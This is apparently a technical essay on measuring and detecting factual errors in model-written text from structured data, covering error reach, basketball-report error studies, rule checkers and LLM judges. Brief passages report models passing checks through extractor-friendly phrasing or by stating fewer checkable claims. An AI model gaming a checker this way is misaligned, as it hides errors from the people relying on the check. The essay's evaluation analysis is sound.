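The order of the checks matters too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search. It argues that such tests depend on the cited web addresses being real, while 3% to 13% of them are fabricated. A test that leaves out pages it can't open drops some of the worst citations from the count, which raises the measured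 share of supported claims.

Having the right document doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In the study of the Spanish plume, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles. Every tool recognized the 18 articles that discussed the weather pattern in any depth. But the tools also classified between 40% and 79% of the other 84 as substantial, although those articles mentioned it only in passing. The phrase appeared in each of them, much as 0.1000 appeared in the agent's files.

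## How many errors structured fields can reveal

Every record omits some information, and checking text against the record's fields cannot reveal errors about what it omits. Bibliographic fields, for example, don't include a paper's findings, so a check against them would miss a misstated finding.

*Claim coverage* is the share of all claims in a text to which some invariant applies. If we count nine claims in the summary of run R-118, invariants apply to seven of them, so coverage is 78%. *Error reach* is the share of all errors that are of a kind some invariant could contradict. A checker can find only errors within reach, and it usually misses some of those too. If a text contains E errors, of which R are within reach, and the checker finds D, then

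D/E = (R/E) · (D/R).

Total recall is error reach times recall within reach. A checker that finds 90% of the errors within reach finds only 27% of all errors if its error reach is 30%.

Coverage is much easier to measure than error reach, because a program can count the claims that received a verdict. But error reach can be much lower than coverage. Suppose a text has 1,000 claims and 80% coverage, with errors in 1% of the covered claims and 10% of the rest. That makes 8 errors in covered claims and 20 in the others, so error reach is at most 8/28, or 29%. A model that copies numbers accurately but guesses at explanations would produce error rates like these. Error reach could be even lower, because a false claim such as "its best result yet" might pass a weak test.

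### 1,214 errors in 60 game reports

To measure error reach, someone first has to find all the errors by hand. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a protocol for doing this with basketball reports. The reports came from three neural networks published between 2017 and 2020, including the one by Wiseman and colleagues. These systems are now outdated, but few later studies have looked for errors so thoroughly.

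Three people recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform read each report, which was about 300 words long. They marked every error, gave its type and wrote a correction. To qualify, they had to find at least 70% of the errors in a text that others had already annotated. Of 18 candidates, four passed and three took the job. Each report took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 in total. A majority vote decided whether something was an error and what type it was.

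Two of the protocol's rules affect the counts. First, annotators marked statements that were false in the real world, whether or not the system's data covered them, so a correct guess about a team's next opponent was not an error. Second, when a sentence could be corrected in several ways, they chose the correction with the fewest changes. Suppose a report gives Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill. The annotators would mark one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers, so many misattributions count as name errors.

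Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, published the counts for 60 reports.

| Type of error | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 474 | 39% | A first-half score of 59–42 that was really 46–52 |
| Word | 334 | 28% | "Out-scored", about the team with fewer points |
| Name | 317 | 26% | The wrong day of the week |
| Context | 51 | 4% | A player who "added 15 points", but for the other team |
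| Not checkable | 37 | 3% | A player's average for the season so far |
| Other | 1 | 0.1% | A phrase that makes no sense |

Names and numbers make up 65% of the errors, so a reasonable first guess is that a check that compares values could catch about that share. A programmer could extend the check to some of the word errors. For example, 23 of them misuse "double-double", which means that a player reached ten in exactly two of five statistics. Code can test that easily. It would have more trouble with "led", which accounts for 40 errors, because one player might lead the team in scoring with 25 points while a teammate with 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists arguably had the better game.

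Some of the name errors could not be detected from the data the systems had. Reports often ended by mentioning the next game, which the data did not cover, so the opponent and day the systems generated were usually wrong. A checker with the league's schedule could have caught these errors. The errors a checker can catch therefore depend on the records it can consult as well as on its rules.

Thomson and Reiter used an earlier set of 21 reports to test the RotoWire extraction metric, which turns a text into records and looks them up in the data. It found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it can't detect other types. Names and numbers make up about 65% of the errors in the table, so at these rates the metric would find about 24% of all errors.

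Most of the errors the metric misses are ones the structured data could reveal. For instance, it missed a false first-half score because the data list points by quarter and the metric doesn't add two quarters together. Published systems had scored over 90% on this metric, yet the most accurate of the three systems tested here averaged 15 errors per report.

### Errors that every program missed

Thomson and Reiter then invited other researchers to find the errors in 30 new reports, which contained 622 errors in total. Four teams took part. The table shows the share of each type of error that their methods found, and how many of the errors they flagged were real.

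| Method | Names | Numbers | Words | Context | Not checkable | All errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 75% | 78% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 36% | 70% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, software only | 59% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 0% | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 31% |
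| Laval University, software and one person | 92% | 86% | 68% | 75% | 24% | 84% | 88% |

Eurecom's program converted claims into queries, much like Scrutinizer, and handled only numbers and a few words with an obvious counterpart in the data, such as "defeated". The best automatic method instead used fixed rules to turn the game's data into true sentences. It then picked the sentences most similar to the one it was checking, and a language model compared them. It found half of the word errors, but it checked each sentence separately, so it could not detect that a player mentioned in the previous sentence was on the other team.

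No program found any of the context errors. A person working from Laval's highlighted text found three quarters of them, so they weren't especially hard to find. The same person rejected about half of the software's correct flags on uncheckable claims, perhaps because four out of five flags of that type were wrong.

All the automatic methods missed 84 of the 622 errors (14%). Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence they were in:

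- 27 were in simple statements. One report credited Buddy Hield with 29 points and other statistics that belonged to Eric Gordon.
- 26 were in comparisons between the teams, such as one team "out-scoring" the other 28–28.
- 14 were in claims about the "only other" player to do something.
- 11 required data from outside the game, such as averages over earlier games or the schedule.
- 6 described a group of players wrongly.

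"Only other" claims, like the earlier one about M2 and the 180 tasks, require the preceding sentences as well as the data.

Only 11 of the 84 errors that every program missed needed data from outside the game. The statistics and the surrounding sentences could have settled most of the other 73. For example, a rule that a team must have more points to outscore its opponent would have rejected 28–28. The fields could therefore have revealed most of these errors in principle, but somebody would have had to write the rules and the software would have had to read the sentences correctly.

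Thomson and Reiter warned that the share of errors that the programs miss could grow as text generators learn to avoid simple errors. If a better generator made 90% fewer of the 538 errors that at least one program found, but just as many of the other 84, about 54 of the first kind would remain. The programs together would then miss 61% of all errors instead of 14%.

Names and numbers already made up a slightly smaller share of errors for the newest of the three generators (58%) than for the oldest (67%). The newest made 5.5 number errors per report, compared with 10.4 for the oldest, but 1.7 context errors, compared with 0.3.

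### Newer models get fewer values wrong

Song and colleagues provide the best comparison for language models. They had GPT-5.1 mark errors in texts written from structured data. The table shows the average number of errors per text, across 100 texts for each of five subjects. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | All errors | Share incorrect |
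|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 2.31 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1.32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 21% |

An incorrect statement contradicts the data, so some invariant could in principle expose it, but no field contradicts a statement labelled "not checkable". GPT-4.1 made about one eleventh as many incorrect statements as the smallest model, but about as many uncheckable ones. The share of errors that invariants could expose was therefore at most about two thirds for the smallest model and about a fifth for GPT-4.1. In 100 reports on ice hockey games, GPT-4.1 made one incorrect statement and 36 that the data couldn't confirm.

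All four models date from 2025, and current ones probably get fewer values wrong. It is harder to guess whether they also add fewer unsupported statements, because that depends on training as well as ability. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B further on human-written descriptions of structured data, its uncheckable statements fell from 0.35 to 0.08 per text. Incorrect statements fell only from 0.50 to 0.41, so they again made up two thirds of the errors.

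The exact shares also depend heavily on the judge. In the 240 texts that people checked, GPT-5.1 marked 80 passages as not checkable, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked only 25. Comparing these figures with those from the basketball reports is even riskier, because the definitions differ. Thomson and Reiter counted a wrong guess about the next opponent as a name error, whereas Song and colleagues' scheme would label it "not checkable". Some of the apparent shift since 2021 may come from this relabelling. The trend within the table doesn't have this problem, since the same judge applied the same scheme to all four models.

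Studies of texts that models wrote from other texts find a similar mix. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), four models rewrote citizens' contributions to public consultations to make them clearer. Of the models' errors, 72% were analysis or conclusions that weren't in the original, even though the models were told to add nothing. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short advertising texts that a model wrote from hotel descriptions. Crowd workers marked uncheckable content in 20% of the texts, misleading content in 19% and incorrect content in 7%. But experts reviewed a sample of these marks and found no error in just over half, so the percentages are probably too high.

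It is less clear how many errors structured fields can reveal in news, where AI assistants usually answer without a source record. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In announcing the results, the EBU (2025) reported major inaccuracies in 20% of answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, in 31%. Gemini accounted for much of the 31%. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

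Some of the inaccuracies were simple. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of its part in the study, reports that one assistant named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. A dated table of office holders would have revealed the error. So simple errors may still be common when a model relies on its memory or a web search, even if they are rare when it writes from a record.

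Other failures involve no wrong value. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right but still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor judgement about context.

People also make many simple errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 234 correction notices in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and counted 121 errors in words, 79 in numbers and 30 in longer phrases. This count probably understates subtler problems, because a newspaper is more likely to correct a wrong number than a true but misleading sentence.

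### Training a model to pass

Developers can also use a checker to train the writing model, which changes the mix of errors on purpose. Nie, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Consistency Verification into Neural Data-to-Document Generation*, tried this with the basketball data. During training, an extractor turned the model's text into records and looked them up in the game's statistics. The names and numbers in each record then earned a reward of

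1.5 · (s − ⅔),

where s is 1 if the data contain the record and 0 if they don't. A supported record earned 0.5 and an unsupported one lost 1. A second reward of the same form favoured records that also appeared in the article a journalist had written about the game.

With both rewards, the share of extracted records that the data supported rose from 75.4% to 81.1%. The number of extracted records per report stayed at 22, so the model didn't achieve this by saying less. However, Nie and colleagues measured the improvement with the same kind of extractor that had supplied the rewards, so some of the gain may come from phrasing that suits the extractor.

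The quality of the check also mattered. When the first reward used a much weaker extractor, whose records were right only 46% of the time, the share of supported records fell to 73.6%, below the level without any reward.

The model receives no direct penalty for a false statement that the extractor can't turn into a record. Both the original model and the retrained one wrote that Orlando had "won two straight" games, which the data for a single game can't confirm. Nie and colleagues left such statements for future work.

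The same thing happens without any training if a writer revises a text until a checker finds no more errors. Basketball reports in Thomson and Reiter's collection averaged 20 errors, about 13 of them in names and numbers. If a writer fixed only those 13, the report would be much better, but a check on names and numbers would miss all seven remaining errors, so its recall on the finished text would be zero. A clean result would then be weak evidence about how many errors are left, so someone has to measure them by other means.

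A writer can also pass a check more easily by making fewer checkable claims, and Nguyen and Bagci's agent added fewer numbers when each one needed a recipe.

### What a text leaves out

A summary that reports M2's rise to 76.3% but omits M1's score of 80% on the same tasks contains no false value. An omission isn't a claim, so claim coverage and the error counts above both exclude it. Song and colleagues explicitly told their annotators not to mark omissions, and Kasner and colleagues point out that marking passages is a poor way to record them.

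A text can contain few errors and still leave out important content, so ranking models by error count alone can favor the less informative one. Song and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-32B on short restaurant descriptions and another on more varied material. The restaurant version made no errors in 100 ice hockey reports, and the other made about two. But GPT-5.1 rated the restaurant version only 2.6 out of 5 for covering the important content, compared with 4.0 for the other.

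A text can also include too much. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, a fixed template was 99.9% accurate and stated 54 facts per game, compared with 17 in the journalists' articles. Only 24% of the template's facts appeared in those articles, and the template still left out 28% of what the journalists had reported.

A text can mislead through its choice of values even when every number is correct. One of Song and colleagues' example texts describes a table of Covid vaccinations in Thailand. It correctly gives the first value, 0.0 per hundred people in February 2021, and the last, 79.51 in September 2022. But the share had already reached 77.36 by the end of March 2022 and barely rose after that, whereas a reader who sees only the two endpoints might imagine a steady rise throughout.

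Kasner and colleagues' guidelines call a statement misleading if it is technically true but leaves out important information or distorts the context. People find this hard to judge consistently. Song and colleagues' three annotators scored only 0.03 for agreement on misleading statements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rules can catch an omission if someone has decided in advance what a text must contain. A team could require every summary that reports a rise to include the earlier score and the results of all other models on the same tasks. Fan and colleagues' program similarly put the adjusted and unadjusted numbers of brain connections into one statement. Without such a list, even strong judges disagree. When Song and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini to rate coverage, the two agreed fairly well on descriptions meant to include every fact (0.74) but much less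 on ice hockey reports (0.28), where each judge had to decide what was important.

### Estimating what the checks don't reach

A checker's own output can't show how many errors it missed, but a random sample that people check by hand can. If they check n claims and find no errors, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a check finds no errors in 100 claims, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 2.95%. With no errors in 300 claims, it is about 1%. For n claims with no errors, the limit is approximately 3/n. One error in 100 claims raises the limit to 4.7%.

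It helps to sample each verdict separately. Suppose that a team's summaries contain 10,000 claims in a month. People check all the claims that the software flagged and 200 from each of the other two groups:

| Verdict | Claims | Checked by hand | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 150 | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Consistent | 7,000 | 200 | 1 | 35 |
| Not reached | 2,850 | 200 | 12 | 171 |

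The software found 120 of an estimated 326 errors, a recall of 37%. If we count the errors among the "consistent" claims as within reach, error reach is 155/326, or 48%, and recall within reach is 120/155, or 77%. The team would gain more from adding new fields or a model judge than from improving its existing rules.

These estimates are rough. One error in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, which would mean about 165 errors among the consistent claims instead of 35 and lower total recall to 26%. The sample should also include sentences that the extractor dropped, because they never received a verdict. Checking 100 claims from five texts gives a less precise estimate than checking 100 claims from 100 texts, since one misunderstanding can produce several errors in the same text.

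The calculation also assumes that checkers notice every error. For 117 of the 418 errors in Thomson and Reiter's first 21 reports, one of the three annotators had marked nothing. Each annotator therefore overlooked about 9% of the errors on average, even though all three had passed a test and followed basketball. If a checker notices only 91% of errors, finding none in 100 claims gives an upper limit of 3.2%. The true miss rate is probably higher than 9%, because the 418 don't include errors that at least two annotators overlooked.

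Planting known errors is a way to test both software and people. Schmidtová and colleagues planted a hotel text that described views across the Hudson River, although the hotel was in Dubai. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the checks, but two of the three language models did.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a text contains. If a checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 20 real ones, the text probably contained about 25 real errors, assuming both kinds are equally hard to find. That assumption often fails because wrong numbers are easier to plant than misleading context. The best program in Thomson and Reiter's competition found 69% of all errors, but a team that planted only wrong numbers would have measured its recall as 78%.

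A better approach is to use the random sample to learn how common each kind of error is, plant errors of each kind to measure recall, and combine the two:

total recall = Σₖ (share of kind k) · (recall for kind k).

Weighting the best program's recall for each error type by that type's share of the errors in the 60 reports gives 0.39 · 0.78 + 0.26 · 0.75 + 0.28 · 0.51, or about 64%. This is below 69% because the competition's reports had a larger share of wrong names and numbers. With GPT-4.1's mix of errors, a checker that caught three quarters of the incorrect statements and nothing else would find only about 15% of all errors.

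## What fixed rules add to a model judge

A model judge can assess claims that no field in the source data covers. If it also catches wrong numbers, a team could do without fixed rules. Two studies from 2026 ran rules and model judges on the same material, and their results at first appear to conflict.

### Averaging rules with a judge

Răduță and colleagues describe HALO, a system of layered checks from their employer, the software vendor FlowX.AI. Its rules check each value against the source and score it by adding up weighted signals. For an invoice total of €1,234.56, finding the exact string in the document adds 0.30, finding it beside a label such as "Total Due" adds 0.40, and a valid currency format and a plausible size add 0.15 each. A correct total scores 1. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, only the format and size checks pass, so the score falls to 0.30.

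To test the idea on public data, they wrote a simpler program that looks for exact and approximate matches, checks the arithmetic between values, and combines the results into one score per text. The signals they list for this version don't include the nearby label, which has the most weight in the invoice example, so a value that appears in the source but is used in the wrong role could pass.

They ran it on 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, the dataset in which people marked unsupported passages. A third of the texts answer questions, a third summarize news, and a third describe restaurants and bars from structured records. A text counted as faulty if it had at least one marked passage. Two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then judged the same texts.

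The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty text gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision gives more weight to the texts with the highest risk scores.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.640 | 0.416 |
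| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.846 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.843 | 0.694 |
| Average of rules and Claude | 0.841 | 0.692 |
| Average of rules and GPT | 0.837 | 0.705 |

Averaging fixed rules with a model judge seems to have made almost no difference. It lowered AUROC slightly, which led Răduță and colleagues to conclude that averaging is the wrong way to combine the two, but it also raised average precision by 0.011 with both judges.

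Averaging a fixed rule's score with a model judge's score can obscure an error that the rule has caught. Suppose a summary of run R-118 wrongly says that M2 passed 193 tasks. A comparison with the field "passed" gives a risk of 1, but a judge that overlooks the error gives 0.1. The average is 0.55, the same as for a summary that both methods rate as mildly doubtful. Răduță and colleagues suggest learning the weights from data or letting either method flag a summary on its own, but tested neither.

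### An F1 of 0.776

Răduță and colleagues call their rules a strong detector for text written from structured records, where the F1 was 0.776. Whether that score is strong depends on how many of the texts were faulty. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found errors in 68.6% of all 6,198 texts of this type. Neither paper gives the number of faulty texts among the 900 in the test set, but the precision and recall that Răduță and colleagues report, for each task and overall, are consistent with each other only if about 579 were faulty.

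A program that flagged all 900 texts would therefore have a precision of 579/900, or 0.643, and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be

2 · 0.643 · 1 / (0.643 + 1) = 0.783,

which is higher than the rules' 0.776. An early judge seems to have done just that. In Niu and colleagues' test, GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100%, a precision of 64.3% and an F1 of 78.3% on these texts.

The rules did nearly the same. They flagged about 843 of the 900 texts, including 292 of the 321 sound ones. Of the 57 texts they passed, about 28 contained an error, so a pass was weak evidence that a text was sound. The F1 is therefore no evidence that the rules are strong, though they do carry some information, since their AUROC on these texts was 0.667. Răduță and colleagues set the threshold on all three tasks together, and a separate threshold for each might have worked better.

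The mixture of tasks distorts the overall figures too. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tried a classifier that calls every text from a structured record faulty and every other text sound. It never reads the text, yet it had an AUROC of 0.71 on one model's RAGTruth responses. On the 2,700 texts in the HALO test, it would catch 579 of about 943 faulty texts and wrongly flag 321 of about 1,757 sound ones. For a yes-or-no classifier,

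AUROC = (1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.614 − 0.183) / 2 ≈ 0.72.

That is higher than the rules' 0.640. Similarly, Răduță and colleagues found that withholding the half of the texts with the worst rule scores raised the share of sound texts among the rest from 65.1% to 76.0%. Withholding every text written from a record, only a third of the total, would raise it to about 80%. The mixture of tasks may also account for part of the judges' scores, which the paper doesn't report by task.

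The test is also a poor measure of how well rules work in general. According to Niu and colleagues, each record has fields such as parking, WiFi and outdoor seating, along with up to three customer reviews. Many of these fields hold "true" or "false", and a search for matching values can't connect those to a phrase like "guests can eat on the terrace". The annotators also marked it as an error if a text said that a restaurant lacked something when the field was empty. A programmer who knew these records could write a rule for each case, but the HALO program was generic.

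### 129 claims, checked twice

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the rules of their word-matching checker with a model, Claude Opus 5.5, on individual numbers. For each number, the model received the surrounding text, the three best-matching entries from the agent's files and the human annotators' guide.

Across all 211 labelled claims, Opus accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributions, the kind of error the checker was designed to catch. But the checker also accepted far fewer numbers overall. On the 129 claims that the team hadn't used for tuning, Opus accepted 97% of the supported numbers and the checker accepted 54%, and both had a precision of 89%.

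The totals for these 129 claims show how often the two agreed:

| Checker | Opus | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| accepts | doesn't accept | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| doesn't accept | accepts | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| doesn't accept | doesn't accept | 22 | 3 | 19 |

The checker found no supported number that Opus had missed. It helped by splitting the numbers Opus accepted into a group of 52 that were almost all right and a group of 50 of which a fifth were wrong.

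A team could use the two verdicts in several ways. In the next table, a missed error is an unsupported number that gets through, and a false alarm is a supported number held for human review.

| A number passes if | Missed errors (of 35) | False alarms (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| the checker accepts it | 6 | 43 |
| Opus accepts it | 11 | 3 |
| both accept it | 1 | 43 |
| either accepts it | 16 | 3 |

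Accepting a number that passes either check is worse than using Opus alone, because it accepts five more errors and no more supported numbers. Requiring a number to pass both cuts the missed errors from 11 to 1, but people then have to review 77 numbers instead of 27. The extra 50 reviews may be worthwhile for a paper that others will build on, but not for an internal memo.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review. This saves computation because the model skips the certified numbers. But on these claims, the approach would let through six wrong numbers, five of which Opus would have stopped. If there is computation to spare, it makes more sense to run the model on the certified numbers too. Five claims is a small sample, however. Even if Opus were right in only 55% of such disagreements with the checker,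 it would be right in all five about one time in twenty.

### Why the results differ

The HALO test judged whole texts, which puts rules at a disadvantage because a low error rate on single claims can cause many sound texts to be rejected. For example, suppose a rule wrongly flags 5% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag 54% of texts that contain 15 claims, all of them true (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

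Alignment also matters. The HALO program mostly checked whether a value occurs in the source, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also compares the surrounding words. That checker also selected the entries that Opus saw, because an agent's files are far too large to paste into a prompt. Their experiment therefore compared rules with a model that relied on the same rules to find its evidence. The HALO test didn't need to select entries for its judges, because a restaurant's record and a few reviews fit easily into a prompt.

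The tasks differ too. Every claim in the second study was a number, which the rules could handle. In RAGTruth, unsupported additions were more common than contradictions, and a program that looks for values is little help with an invented remark about a restaurant's atmosphere. Rules should therefore help a judge most when the text is full of numbers and the source is too large to read. For a short restaurant description, a judge may need them only for a few awkward fields.

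### Either alarm or both

The checker in the second study had no "contradicted" verdict, so withholding a number meant only that no certificate was available. Invariants can produce real alarms, and combining those with a judge's alarms works differently.

Take an invented set of 1,050 claims, of which 50 are false. A judge catches 40 of the false claims and wrongly flags 20 true ones. The rules reach fewer kinds of error, so they catch 20 and wrongly flag 10. If their mistakes are independent, the combinations give these results:

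| Alarm raised by | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Rules alone | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 44 | 6 | 30 |
| Both must agree | 16 | 34 | 0 |

If a flag from either method is enough, the system misses an error only when both methods miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12. If both methods must flag an error, false alarms almost disappear, but the system misses more errors than the rules alone would.

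Independence is a strong assumption. Răduță and colleagues describe the share of errors that escape HALO as the product of the layers' individual misses, which is true only under that assumption. In general,

P(both miss) = m_J · m_R + c,

where m_J and m_R are the miss rates of the judge and the rules, and c is the covariance of their misses. If the rules catch only errors that the judge catches anyway, c is 0.08 and P(both miss) is 0.20, the judge's own miss rate. The rules then add ten false alarms and catch nothing new. If they catch all ten errors that the judge misses, no error escapes. The same rules, with the same recall, can therefore be worth anything from nothing to a perfect result.

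Real methods' misses are not independent. In Thomson and Reiter's competition on basketball reports, 84 of the 622 errors were missed by all four automatic methods. If the misses had been independent, the number would have been about 43.

Some errors are harder for every method to catch, such as those in claims that depend on an earlier sentence. Methods can also miss errors because they share a component. If the rules and the judge use the same extractor, neither checks a sentence that the extractor drops. If the extractor gets a field wrong, both will flag a correct sentence. Requiring both to flag an error doesn't prevent this false alarm, and their agreement makes it look more convincing.

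The choice between the two policies should depend on the rule. A claim that M2 passed more tasks than it attempted is wrong even if a judge accepts it, so the rule's alarm alone is enough to flag it. A mismatch between a p-value and its test statistic may only mean that the author corrected the p-value, so it makes sense to have a judge look for a correction before flagging the result.

### Showing the judge the result of a query

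A system can also give the judge the output of the rules and let it decide, instead of combining two verdicts. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the same RAGTruth test set. In its system, TeQHallu, Gemini 2.5 Flash turns the source into an SQL database and writes queries about the claims in the text. Ordinary database software runs the queries, and the model then reconsiders its first verdict using the results.

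The table covers the 900 texts written from structured records. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming 579 faulty texts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Missed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 76.6% | 95.5% | 85.0% | 169 | 26 |
| Gemini with the source as a list of attributes and values | 81.1% | 95.5% | 87.7% | 129 | 26 |
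| Gemini with SQL queries | 86.8% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 79 | 58 |

The queries cut false alarms by more than half but doubled the number of faulty texts the judge missed. Laying the facts out as a simple list, without SQL, produced much of the improvement in F1. A small judge trained on RAGTruth's examples did better than any of these, with an F1 of 91.6%, so a team with thousands of labelled texts may gain more from training than from queries.

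Vukovic and colleagues also tested a strict comparison of database identifiers, which appears too rigid to decide by itself but useful as evidence for a model judge. Averaged over the three tasks, the comparison alone had an F1 of 39.7%, compared with 61.6% for Gemini alone. When Gemini could see the same identifiers and make the final decision, F1 rose to 69.7%, and the full system reached 71.3%.

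The benefit depends on the model. With the full system, average F1 rose from 64.9% to 67.2% for Qwen3 and from 64.3% to 65.4% for Llama 3.3, but stayed at about 69% for GPT-OSS. The system also takes five model calls instead of one and more than five times as much input.

Its two sources of evidence aren't independent either, since the same model builds the database, writes the queries and gives the verdict. Vukovic and colleagues inspected 150 of the databases and found that 22 had lost information from the source, and eight of those led to a wrong verdict. If the data are already in a database, as with R-118, a team can skip the conversion and avoid the errors it introduces.

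*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses simple comparisons to train a judge. A program scores each name, number and phrase in an answer by matching strings, similarity in meaning and shared numbers, with different weights for each type. It repeats the scoring after removing the best passage or changing details such as punctuation, because support that disappears so easily may be a coincidence. A language model then learns to mark the items that scored badly. The trained model reached an AUROC of 0.879 with Llama 2 13B. Only the trained model runs in use, so a person who doubts a verdict has no rule to read.

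### Dividing the claims

The simplest combination checks each claim with the method that suits it, as Sigloch and Benzmüller do for reports on medical devices. When they removed information from the reports, exact comparison of values detected 90% of the omissions, and similarity scores for statements detected 65%. They didn't test what either method adds to the other, or include a model judge.

*CasualSynth* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. It checks whether generated texts agree with a fixed list of facts, such as diagnoses and vital signs. Rules extract the values with a precision above 99.5%, and a small trained model classifies whether free-text descriptions, such as those of symptom severity, follow from the facts. Together they agreed with human annotators 97.8% of the time in one test. The task is easier than checking an ordinary report because the facts each text should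 contain are specified in advance.

Dividing the claims lets code do the arithmetic, in which models still make avoidable mistakes. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026), a system for writing about personal health data, code normally compares the readings and a language model only writes the text. When a model did the comparisons too, 16.9% of the numerical claims were wrong or unsupported. A judge that has to calculate M2's rise from 0.71 to 0.7625 could make the same kind of mistake, whereas code can compute it with a single subtraction.

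Many sentences need both the rules and the judge. "M2 passed 183 of 240 tasks because it planned better" contains two numbers for the rules to check and an explanation for the judge to check. If the extractor passes on the whole sentence as one claim, the rules could mark it all "consistent", including the explanation, because the numbers match. The extractor therefore has to split the sentence before the claims are routed. The judge should also receive the complete sentence so that it can check the words around the numbers.
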